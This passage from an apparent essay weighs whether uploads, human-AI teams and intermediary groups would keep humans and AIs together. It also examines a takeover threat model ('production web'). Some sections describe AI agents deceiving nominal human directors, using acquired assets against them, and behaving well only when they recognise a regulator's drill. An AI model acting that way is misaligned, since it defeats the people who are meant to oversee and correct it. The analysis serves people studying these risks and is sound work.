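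Humans could also lose property without any theft. *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions the risk that others could manoeuvre it away from them, but does not consider the risk large. That may be an underestimate, because an em lawyer could spend six weeks looking for ways to exploit a contract in the hour a human takes to read it. Humans would have to hire their own ems and trust them.

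### Caplan's compounding risk

Caplan objects that a human year is an extremely long time for ems, so a risk that looks negligible to each generation of ems soon adds up for humans. He writes that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

At 0.5% per generation, the cumulative chance reaches 40% after about 102 generations, since 0.995 multiplied by itself 102 times is 0.60. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed live through 1,000 years in one human year, so a new generation would have to arrive about every ten em years to reach 40% in that time. With ordinary 25-year generations, there would be 40 generations and an 18% chance. If a generation means a working career of a century, there would be only ten, and the chance would be about 5%.

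The calculation also assumes that each generation's decision is independent of the last. Suppose instead that ems have a lasting character that nobody knows in advance. They have a 10% chance of being dangerous, with a 5% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 90% chance of being harmless. The risk from the first generation is still 0.5% on average, but the total risk over 102 generations is only about 10%, and it would never rise above 10%.

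| Generations per human year | Length of each, as ems experience it | Yearly risk if generations are independent | Yearly risk if ems are either dangerous or harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | About 10 years | 40% | 9.9% |
| 40 | 25 years | 18% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 100 years | 4.9% | 4.0% |

A lasting character is more plausible for ems than for humans, because each new generation would consist largely of copies of the same thousand people. If one generation respected human property, the next probably would too. In the example, forty generations without ems seizing human property would reduce the estimated chance that they are dangerous from 10% to 1.4%.

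But the risk could also grow over time. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment of the book, Caplan argues that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few generations, making conflict more likely. If the risk started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each generation, it would reach 4% by the fortieth generation, and the cumulative risk for the year would be 56%. Caplan's 40% could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low, depending mainly on whether later ems still share institutions with humans.

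Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that the em era might last only a year or two, with little he could say about what would follow. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, likewise does not consider emulation a stable end state, though she thinks it might help people build safe AI. In a reply with the same main title as Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, Caplan complained that his own argument implied humanity would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson whether it was wrong.

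Hanson came closer to an answer in a public debate with Caplan in October 2016. Caplan then reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least" 30%, and was not sure what he had actually said.

Even as an upper limit, a 30% chance of extermination is high for a "reasonable hope". Spread over 40 independent generations, it is about 0.9% per generation, which is more than Caplan assumed. Hanson's figure also covers only extermination. Ems might take people's property without killing them, so his upper limit for expropriation should presumably be higher.

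### Whether ems would be slaves

Caplan himself does not expect a revolt. He thinks a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves "with little human personality".

Caplan predicts that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard ems as human. He points out that humans would initially choose which brains to copy, and self-interest would lead them to choose submissive ones. He thinks that without moral or legal barriers, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker could do. With ems, they could find out by offering a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and recording the best performance. They could then inflict pain on any later copy that fell short. Ems bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a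 great outcome.

Hanson responded with *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the history and economics of slavery. Some owners controlled nearly everything workers did, using pain to enforce it, as on galleys and cotton plantations. When work needed judgment or goodwill, owners often gave people more discretion and let them keep some of their earnings. Other owners turned slavery into a debt or let people buy their freedom. Hanson concludes that total control suits simple physical work, but that most em jobs would be complex.

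Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. They show that people can do difficult work under terror, but they also had unusual privileges and, after the German invasion, patriotic reasons to work hard. Hanson says that slaves were usually a minority, but enslaved people made up about a third of the American South in 1860 and a large majority on many Caribbean sugar islands.

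Hanson's argument from wages is stronger. If an em's work is worth $1.05 an hour and its computer costs $1, an owner who takes all its earnings gains only five cents an hour. Supervision, or a slight loss of enthusiasm, could easily cost more than that. But low wages would also make freedom less valuable to the em, since an em that quit and found no other job could not pay for its computer for long. Hanson replies that it could stay free by running more slowly.

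In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed people to scan them. The need for volunteers would protect early copies more than later ones. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy.

Caplan presents his prediction of docile slaves and his warning about a revolt as alternatives. If ems are like robots, humans will stay in charge. If ems are like humans, as Hanson believes, they "will probably do terrible things" to the first humans who meet them. Hanson cannot answer this warning by saying that ems would be docile, because he thinks they would have ordinary human personalities.

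Caplan's method of control requires ems that respond to threats of pain but are too docile to rebel. An em that works hard to avoid pain can suffer, or at least behaves exactly as if it could, and it has a motive to get rid of its owner. Owners who relied on threats would therefore depend on having judged an em's docility correctly. If they misjudged one personality, they might be wrong about a million copies at once.

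Docile uploads would not make most humans safe either, because they would obey their owners. Someone with a million obedient upload soldiers could dispossess everyone else, even if none of the uploads wanted to. The conflict would then be between groups of humans, but a pensioner caught in a dispute over land and power stations would be in as much danger as in an upload revolt.

### Clans that act as one

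Grace's mechanism works because plotters have to recruit many parties, any of whom might refuse, but copies of one person might all make the same choice. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a copy of one member at its most alert, test that copy's loyalty in staged situations, and start a fresh copy for each short task. It would delete each copy before new experiences could change its values. Uploads that refused deletion could not work this way, so they would be less productive. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of a computer, uploads that accepted deletion would displace them.

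Some people might be willing from the start to die for a copy of themselves. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. He notes that the question concerns a person's future self and leaves open how someone would feel about dying for a sibling copy.

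Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For ordinary individuals, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. A group that deletes and replaces its members every day could accept those losses and use captured resources to restore its numbers. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace depends on both sides having much to lose from war, but such a group would hardly mind the deaths.

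The same loyalty could help enforce a treaty. Two rival groups could send joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Shulman thinks arrangements like this could eventually unite many groups into a single world power. That power might protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny, perhaps with one loyal copy watching each resident.

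Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the parts of organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones. Copies that learn different jobs will diverge, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan of copies that used a single version everywhere might lose to specialists. Property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from coordination more cheaply. An upload could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

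He also points out that parties with identical values can still coordinate badly. The experiments with shared budgets support this, since agents running on the same model often failed to work together. But those agents had no time to practise, and a clan of ems could spend what felt like centuries improving its methods.

The danger to humans depends on how many clans hold power. Suppose each clan decides as a unit and has a 1% chance of reporting a plot against humans if it hears of one. If power is spread evenly over a thousand clans and the plotters need half of them, they have less than a 1% chance of keeping the plot secret. If they need only ten clans, that chance rises to about 90%. Hanson's prediction that a thousand clans would earn most of the wages leaves open how evenly they would share them. A law against monopolies might protect humans better than a law about how ems must treat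 them.

### Slow computers and secure ones

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude, broadly, that uploads would be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. If uploads arrive while running one at human speed still takes an entire data centre, governments have years to adapt before there are billions of them. But if computers are already fast and cheap, a firm could go from one upload to a million almost immediately.

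They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the start. A more varied first population would make it harder for the clans of a few originals to dominate.

In the post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson agrees about computers, expecting the least disruption if computing power is the last technology to mature and the most if the ability to model brain cells comes last. The argument for hurrying is weaker now than it was in 2014, because current research points towards the more disruptive order. Large data centres already have enough memory, but modellers still lack data about real brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects scanning to remain the main obstacle even after AI automates the analysis, which would also mean that plenty of computers were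 available by the time of the first successful upload.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. They think uploads would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and destabilising if computing time were easy to steal. An upload needs computing time to live as well as to work. A clan that could steal it could multiply and leave less for everyone else, and hackers who broke into a computer might also copy the minds running on it.

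This gives Hanson's retiree argument a firmer basis. Ems would need excellent security to protect themselves from one another, and humans could keep their investments behind the same defences. Ems that tried to weaken those defences to rob humans would expose themselves to other ems. The protection fails if security depends on speed, because an intruder running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of almost three years to work before a human owner checks the account the next day. The recent break-ins by Claude models during security exercises show that even good security companies are sometimes caught off guard.

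Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research on uploads. They think openness would make uploads safer if the computers that run them can be kept secure, but might make them more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

### Clan, speed and the choice of sides

In the world Hanson describes, uploads would rarely act as a single third party. He expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of upload firms and cities. Uploads would also divide by region, age, wealth and speed, by whether they do physical or virtual work, and by whether they remember the human era. A dispute over a new port, for example, would probably set one group of clans and its human investors against another.

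Speed looks like the most important of these divisions for ordinary humans. Working ems would gain from a heavy tax on savings, since they earn little and own even less. Retired ems and humans, who would live at much the same pace, would both oppose the tax because they live on their property. Uploads would therefore be on both sides of the question, depending on whether they live on work or property.

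The alliance would be weaker if the proposal were to take property only from biological humans. Retired ems could support it and keep their own savings, if they trusted that the seizures would stop there. They would have less reason to trust this if many of them owned companies jointly with humans, or if the same courts handled everyone's pensions. Separate laws for uploads would give them more reason to trust it, and could turn uploads into a third party even if they had nothing else in common. The rise of a few dominant clans could also make uploads a third party.

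Hanson's model fits less well if AI comes first. Suppose an AI can do an accountant's work on a tenth of the hardware that an upload needs. Competition between AIs would push wages below the cost of running an upload, just as competition between uploads would have pushed wages below the cost of feeding a human. Uploads, like humans, would then have to live on investments. They would need courts that protect people who no longer work, which would give them a strong reason to side with human pensioners, as long as AIs did not control the electricity that uploads run on.

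## Whether human-AI teams keep their human members

Uploads and powerful implants will probably arrive too late to keep humans and AIs from splitting into separate groups. That leaves human-AI teams, which can prevent the split only while they still have human members.

A firm that cares only about results will keep a person to check an AI's work only if the person is right more often than the AI when the two disagree, by enough to justify the wages and the delay.

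Suppose an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 900 right. A human reviewer overrides 100 of its decisions. In 60 of those, the AI was right and the reviewer introduces a mistake. In 30, the reviewer corrects the AI's mistake, and in the other 10 both are wrong. The team gets 900 − 60 + 30 = 870 claims right, so the firm pays the reviewer's salary and gets 30 more mistakes than it would with the AI alone.

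A reviewer who would get only 700 claims right alone could still help by overriding the AI only on, say, damaged documents that it misreads. If this reviewer corrects 50 of the AI's answers and makes 10 right ones wrong, the team gets 940 right, 40 more than the AI alone. At $2,000 for the whole batch, the review is worth paying for if each extra right answer is worth more than $50.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Once the AI gets 990 of the 1,000 claims right, even a perfect reviewer can add only 10 right answers, and each would have to be worth $200 to cover the same wages.

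### How chess teams stopped needing people

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. People later often cited such teams to argue that humans would stay useful however good computers became.

The most famous evidence came from a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher than the two amateurs, a gap at which the weaker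 player can expect about one point from 300 games without computers.

Raw computing power wasn't enough to win either. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both entries from Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, went out early, though one ran on 16 processors and the other on 32.

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared how different chess engines (programs that choose moves) evaluated each line. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they looked for consequences further ahead than the engines could calculate.

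In the one decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the tournament's server. Dobrov played his first moves instantly and then slowed to two or three minutes a move, so they concluded that he wasn't fully prepared. At move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first. A few moves later, one of their engines still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but they went on to win.

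In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen describes the human's job in such teams as choosing which program to follow when their recommendations differ. One engine might have the better openings and another the better defence. The condition from the insurance example applies here too, except that the person now has to be better than a simple rule at choosing between engines.

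In chess, human-engine teams stayed competitive for about a decade. In 2014 a team called Intagrand won a two-month tournament of 30 players by one point (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In each round, entrants could pick their own moves or let an engine play alone.

But there were signs that a better engine could outweigh a very good human. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* covers a match between the engine Stockfish and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who had help from an older engine rated about 200 points lower. Stockfish won without an opening book or a table of solved endgames. Nakamura's computer was also slower, so he may have improved on the older engine's play, but not by enough to make up for the weaker equipment.

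In 2017 an engine playing alone won a large freestyle chess tournament, and the best human-engine team came third. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) publicised the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be "only a liability". A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most human work. Gwern replied that it was Cowen and Kasparov who had generalised from chess.

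In chess, people remained useful partners to machines for well over ten years after a machine first beat the best human player. That period could be much shorter in fields where AI is improving faster than chess engines did.

### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows engines, and its world championship finals show what happened as engines improved. The figures up to the 30th final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA).

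| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

The 32nd final still had a sole winner, Jon Edwards, but one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error, as he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The CCLA counts 17 decisive games in that final. The player who finished last lost 13 of them, so the other players had at most four decisive results in the 120 games they played against each other.

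*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final, but none of the wins came from play. The former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event, and the ten opponents whose games against him were unfinished each received a win. Those ten now share the title, while the six who had already drawn with him missed out.

The event had produced 55 draws and no wins when Uski (2023) joked in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing.

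So many draws don't prove that the players added nothing, because perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw, and then even a brilliant partner could not produce a win. A cleaner test would be to enter an engine on its own and see whether it also drew every game. Edwards still sees a small role for people, in slow manoeuvres towards a goal dozens of moves away. In one game Edwards found such a plan, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so the rules would have let the opponent claim a draw first.

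Correspondence chess players could bring back human contests by banning engines, as ordinary tournaments do. The rules committee of their federation, the ICCF, discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

### Experiments on teams outside chess

Researchers have compared people, AIs and human-AI teams on hundreds of other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI that predates modern chatbots. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

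On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Teams beat both partners when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment they discuss shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AIs:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
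|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The bird-watchers could tell a bad suggestion from a good one, but people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for overruling the AI. If this is right, people become less useful as AI improves, because the AI makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot.

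A new analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combines 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). If results follow a normal distribution, the second figure means that a random team result beats a random result from the better partner about 40% of the time.

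Only 171 of the comparisons, under 9%, included the AI working alone. An employer could use the rest to decide whether to buy the AI, but not whether to keep the employee afterwards. Choosing the better partner after seeing the results also sets the standard for teams slightly too high, because some partners will have done better by luck.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That is the most hopeful finding for people, though it is only a correlation. In the earlier analysis, the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned the partners separate parts in advance. The poor results may therefore reflect how well people review an AI's work more than how well they work alongside one.

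*AutoAnalysis* is itself the work of a human-AI team. AI agents searched for papers, screened over 15,000 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers designed the study, checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and accept full responsibility for the conclusions. Other people did hardly any of the work that human assistants would once have done.

### Medicine and software

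Results in medicine depend heavily on who the human is. In "GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks" (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, though the study was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

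In "Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions" (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the model's correct suggestion. Real patients can't be dropped from the team, however, because only they can tell the model where they feel pain.

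Working with AI can also weaken the skill that makes a person worth keeping on the team. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, a reviewer who meets the condition today could fail it in a few years even if the AI never improves.

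Programmers have misjudged how much AI was helping them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect on speed. But the programmers' mistake suggests that managers may also misjudge how much people contribute to a team with AI.

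### What people still contribute to research

In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

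At these rates, a competent person easily meets the condition on many tasks. If an agent fails three times in four, someone who can recognise failure will prevent a lot of wasted work. When the task is monitoring training runs, the person is already closer to the insurance reviewer's position.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Someone paid $500,000 a year earns about $2,000 per working day, so the AI may already cost more than the person. That would make saving on wages less important to the firm and avoiding delay more important, because expensive agents may sit idle while the researcher sleeps.

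In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When people graded the work by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

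In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. The last weakness matters most for whether people stay, because a firm that replaced its human reviewers with the same models would often get the wrong verdict. Deciding which of two analyses is better is close to what Cramton and Stephen did with their engines. However, Epoch graded the work against its own standard, and another employer might accept it as it is.

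### Critch's production web

A firm might want to keep its people but be unable to afford them. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition could remove people from whole industries without any AI planning a takeover.

In Critch's story, companies start by buying AI software that advises managers. The managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and it spreads until it takes over jobs at every level, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that automate less fall behind.

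The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with each other, because they can negotiate faster. Firms in materials, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing come to supply everything the others need. Critch calls this self-sufficient network the "production web". Its last human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and for a while everyone enjoys cheap goods.

The companies pursue production in their own sectors, guided by objectives nobody fully understands. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on this web of companies too much to shut it down. It eventually uses up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as clean water and oxygen.

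Speed is a major reason a team might drop its human members. Suppose a contract takes ten rounds of offers. Two automated firms that complete each round within a minute finish within ten minutes. If one of them needs four hours for a person to approve each round, the same contract takes a full working week. Even if the person improved every offer, the firm could lose the contract because of the delay.

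The production web story is less convincing about shareholders. Those who were losing control would have a motive and, at first, the legal power to make their firms keep human managers. They might fail because each shareholder would prefer that other firms bear the cost. A law that applied to every firm would remove that problem, at least within one country. The production web would therefore require slow or divided governments as well as competitive firms, which is plausible but not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues address what institutions might do to people they no longer need.

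### Reasons to keep people anyway

**Liability.** The insurance reviewer looked useless because the example counted every mistake equally. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $100. The 30 extra mistakes then cost $3,000 a batch, and wages add $2,000. If the reviewer would also stop one $10 million disaster in every 1,000 batches, that saves an average of $10,000 a batch, and the firm should keep the reviewer. But if the disaster would harm strangers who cannot sue, the firm saves $5,000 a batch by not having the reviewer. Strict liability therefore gives firms a reason to keep people who can prevent disasters.

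It can also give them a reason to keep someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" could have this effect, because it requires a human promoter with unlimited liability but apparently does not require that person to check anything.

Licensing laws can reserve tasks for qualified people, such as prescribing drugs or flying airliners. This can preserve jobs long after machines have taken over most of the work. Airliners still carry two pilots, though automation does much of the flying. They also used to carry a flight engineer, until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could safely fly the new jets. Licensing rules can change when the evidence or the lobbying changes, and a country that keeps them may lose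 business to one that doesn't.

**Ownership.** Owners can stay in a firm however little they contribute, because nobody else can dismiss them. But they don't have to take part in the work, and those who only read an annual report are hardly members of the team.

**Customers' preferences.** Chess engines have been better than the best human players for decades, but people still watch humans play. Many people will also pay for a human nurse, priest or singer. These preferences protect people who serve other people, but not someone in a firm that sells steel to an automated construction company. The production web consists of firms like that.

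Teams might keep human members because outsiders trust people more than AIs. For example, a bank might lend to a firm only if a person it can question and take to court approves large payments. This reason lasts only until lenders find it easier to check an AI than a person, and it supports keeping a few people in responsible positions rather than thousands of staff.

For all these reasons, many firms will probably keep some people for years after those people stop improving ordinary results. Most of the reasons require only that a person be present, own something or sign a document.

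### Humans under AI command

Teams could also keep many people but put AIs in charge of them. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue this about armies in "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs" (2023). Military writers had often compared future human-machine teams to centaurs, with a human head directing a machine body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more teams to resemble the minotaur, which has a beast's head on a human body. In these teams, people would act under the control, supervision or command of an AI.

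Their reason is that AI is often better at thinking than robots are at moving. Software can compare thousands of plans and track a whole battlefield, while a robot may struggle to climb through a ruined house. A commander who wants to win and lose fewer soldiers may therefore hand planning to AI before handing fighting to robots. The AI shopkeeper Luna, which hires human staff in San Francisco, is a civilian example of the same arrangement.

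Human players may have become almost unnecessary in correspondence chess. A player who enters whatever Stockfish recommends is only carrying out the engine's moves, and can still introduce mistakes, as the clerical error in Edwards's final shows.

People in minotaur teams would have little say in what the team does, but they could have considerable power to stop it. If an AI-run port needs 500 dockers, the dockers can close it by refusing to work. A director whose only job is to sign the accounts could not make a comparable threat. The AI in charge could weaken the dockers' position by hiring replacements quickly, or by dividing the work so finely that none of them knew what it was for. It would no longer need them once robots became cheap and dexterous enough.

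In a conflict between humans and AIs, people at the bottom of a firm might do more to connect the two sides than people at the top. Soldiers are a worrying exception because armies train them to obey, so an AI that commanded loyal human soldiers could use them against other humans.

### Humans in name only

Suppose the three-person firm in the dispute over power stations no longer needs its people. They are still its legal owners and directors. The AI agents prepare every decision, and the directors approve all of them because whenever they intervened, they did more harm than good.

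Such directors still have a stake in both sides. They want the firm to prosper, they have human families, and they would lose their income if AIs seized all human property. But their stake helps keep humans and AIs together only if they can notice a threat to it and respond. Directors who can't tell an honest report from a false one may approve the purchase of a power station that the agents intend to use against them.

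Keeping human members who sign whatever the AI agents put in front of them could be worse than having none. Where the law lets only people or human-owned firms hold property, a director who does this gives the agents access to property they could not otherwise obtain. Courts and neighbours may also be less wary of the team because a human is formally in charge.

Nominal powers can become real in a crisis. When soldiers seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos had handed over most of his political power, but he was still formally commander-in-chief. He appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup, most of the army obeyed him, and the coup collapsed. His title mattered because officers were already inclined to obey whoever held it. The three directors would need agents similarly inclined to obey them, or a switch that worked without the agents' help.

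Regulators could test for both before a crisis. They could insert known mistakes into the decisions awaiting approval and count how many the directors catch, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans. They could also have the directors cancel a profitable deal without warning and see whether the agents comply. The agents might behave well because they recognised a drill, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. A firm that failed both tests would probably follow its agents, and in a conflict over control it would belong with the autonomous AIs, even if its listed directors were human.

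## What happened to groups in between in colonial and trading societies

Some hybrids could keep strong ties to both humans and AIs, much as traders, moneylenders, clerks and soldiers have often worked between rulers and the people they ruled. Some of these intermediaries helped keep the peace, some took a side, and some lost their homes or their lives.

None of the works below compares these groups with uploads, augmented people or human-AI teams, so applying their findings to hybrids is a risky extrapolation.

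The best-known cases are also among the bloodiest, so they exaggerate the danger. *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap* (Jha, 2025) cites James Fearon's count of 709 ethnic minorities that each made up more than 1% of a country's population. At least 14% of them mounted a significant rebellion against the state between 1945 and 1998, which suggests that most did not. But the count covers minorities of every kind and leaves out attacks on minorities that never rebelled.

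### Why people in the middle attract hostility

The sociologist Hubert Blalock introduced the term "middleman minority" in *Toward a Theory of Minority-Group Relations* (1967). He was describing societies with a wide gap between a small elite and a mass of poor people. The elite needs someone to collect rents, lend money and sell goods, and outsiders suit it because they have no following and depend on it for protection. If the poor become angry, the elite can withdraw that protection and let the outsiders take the blame.

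Such groups also exist in modern industrial countries, where the gap is narrower. Bonacich (1973), in *A Theory of Middleman Minorities*, traces these groups to migrants who plan to go home one day. They save hard, choose businesses they can sell quickly, and keep marriage and credit within the group. Cheap loans and loyal family labour let them undercut others. Customers resent their prices, rival shopkeepers lose trade, and workers see their wages threatened. The migrants take this hostility as proof that they were right not to settle, and others see them as disloyal for refusing to.

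This explains steady resentment well, but it doesn't explain why neighbours who have resented a group for fifty years attack it when they do.

### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studied that question in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews. In 1897 Jews made up 11% of the Pale's population, 37% of its moneylenders and 92% of its grain traders. Between 1800 and 1927 there were 638 recorded pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, nearly all in three waves that began in 1881, 1903 and 1917.

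The researchers divided the Pale into 576 squares and recorded whether each had a pogrom in each year. They identified crop failures from estimates of past temperatures and records of government grain aid. They also listed years of political turmoil, such as those with lost wars, assassinations and revolutions. Their statistical model compared each square with itself in other years, allowing for whatever affected the whole region in a given year.

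In an average year, a square had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised that chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices across the region raised it by 3.8. The same shocks did not raise it in calm years. The famine of 1891, the empire's worst, did not lead to pogroms.

When turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, pogroms were also more likely where Jews did more of the lending and trading. The estimated chance ranged from about zero where they had their smallest share of these two occupations to 12.5% where they had all of both.

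Grosfeld and colleagues explain this through debt. Suppose a peasant owes 10 roubles after a failed harvest. The lender could seize a cow worth 6 roubles today, or wait and keep a customer whose future business is worth 12. In a calm year, the lender waits. But if a war or revolution leaves a 40% chance that the customer will still be farming there, waiting is worth only 4.8 roubles, so the lender demands payment. The peasant then loses a kind of insurance when he most needs it. In 1881, for example, the assassination of Tsar Alexander II made many peasants fear a return to serfdom.

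Scapegoating, in which people blame Jews for whatever goes wrong, does not explain this pattern. It would predict attacks after bad harvests even in calm years, and attacks on Jews in any occupation, but places where Jews dominated trade in goods unrelated to farming had no extra pogroms. A breakdown of policing cannot explain the first two waves either, since the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in the pogroms of 1881.

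One weakness is that the occupational figures come from the 1897 census, after the first wave. Another is that Jews may have become lenders more often where people already hated them. Grosfeld and colleagues tested for this by using records of earlier violence and of antisemitic books, and by comparing neighbouring squares. The pattern held. The mechanism is less certain than the pattern, because the evidence for it comes mainly from historians' accounts of how lenders normally treated bad debts. Antisemitism was also widespread, and without it a lender's demand for payment would probably not have set off a pogrom.

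Jews in the region had also suffered for their ties to rulers. In the uprisings of 1648 and 1768, Orthodox rebels fighting Polish nobles killed Jews who managed the nobles' estates. These killings fit Blalock's theory better than the later pogroms do, because most Jews in the Pale were poor and had no special relationship with the tsar.

### Hindus and Muslims in medieval ports

In other places, dependence on outsiders kept the peace for centuries. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) studies South Asian ports where Muslims dominated overseas trade from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca was also an enormous textile market closed to non-Muslims, so Hindu producers needed Muslim merchants to sell their cloth there.

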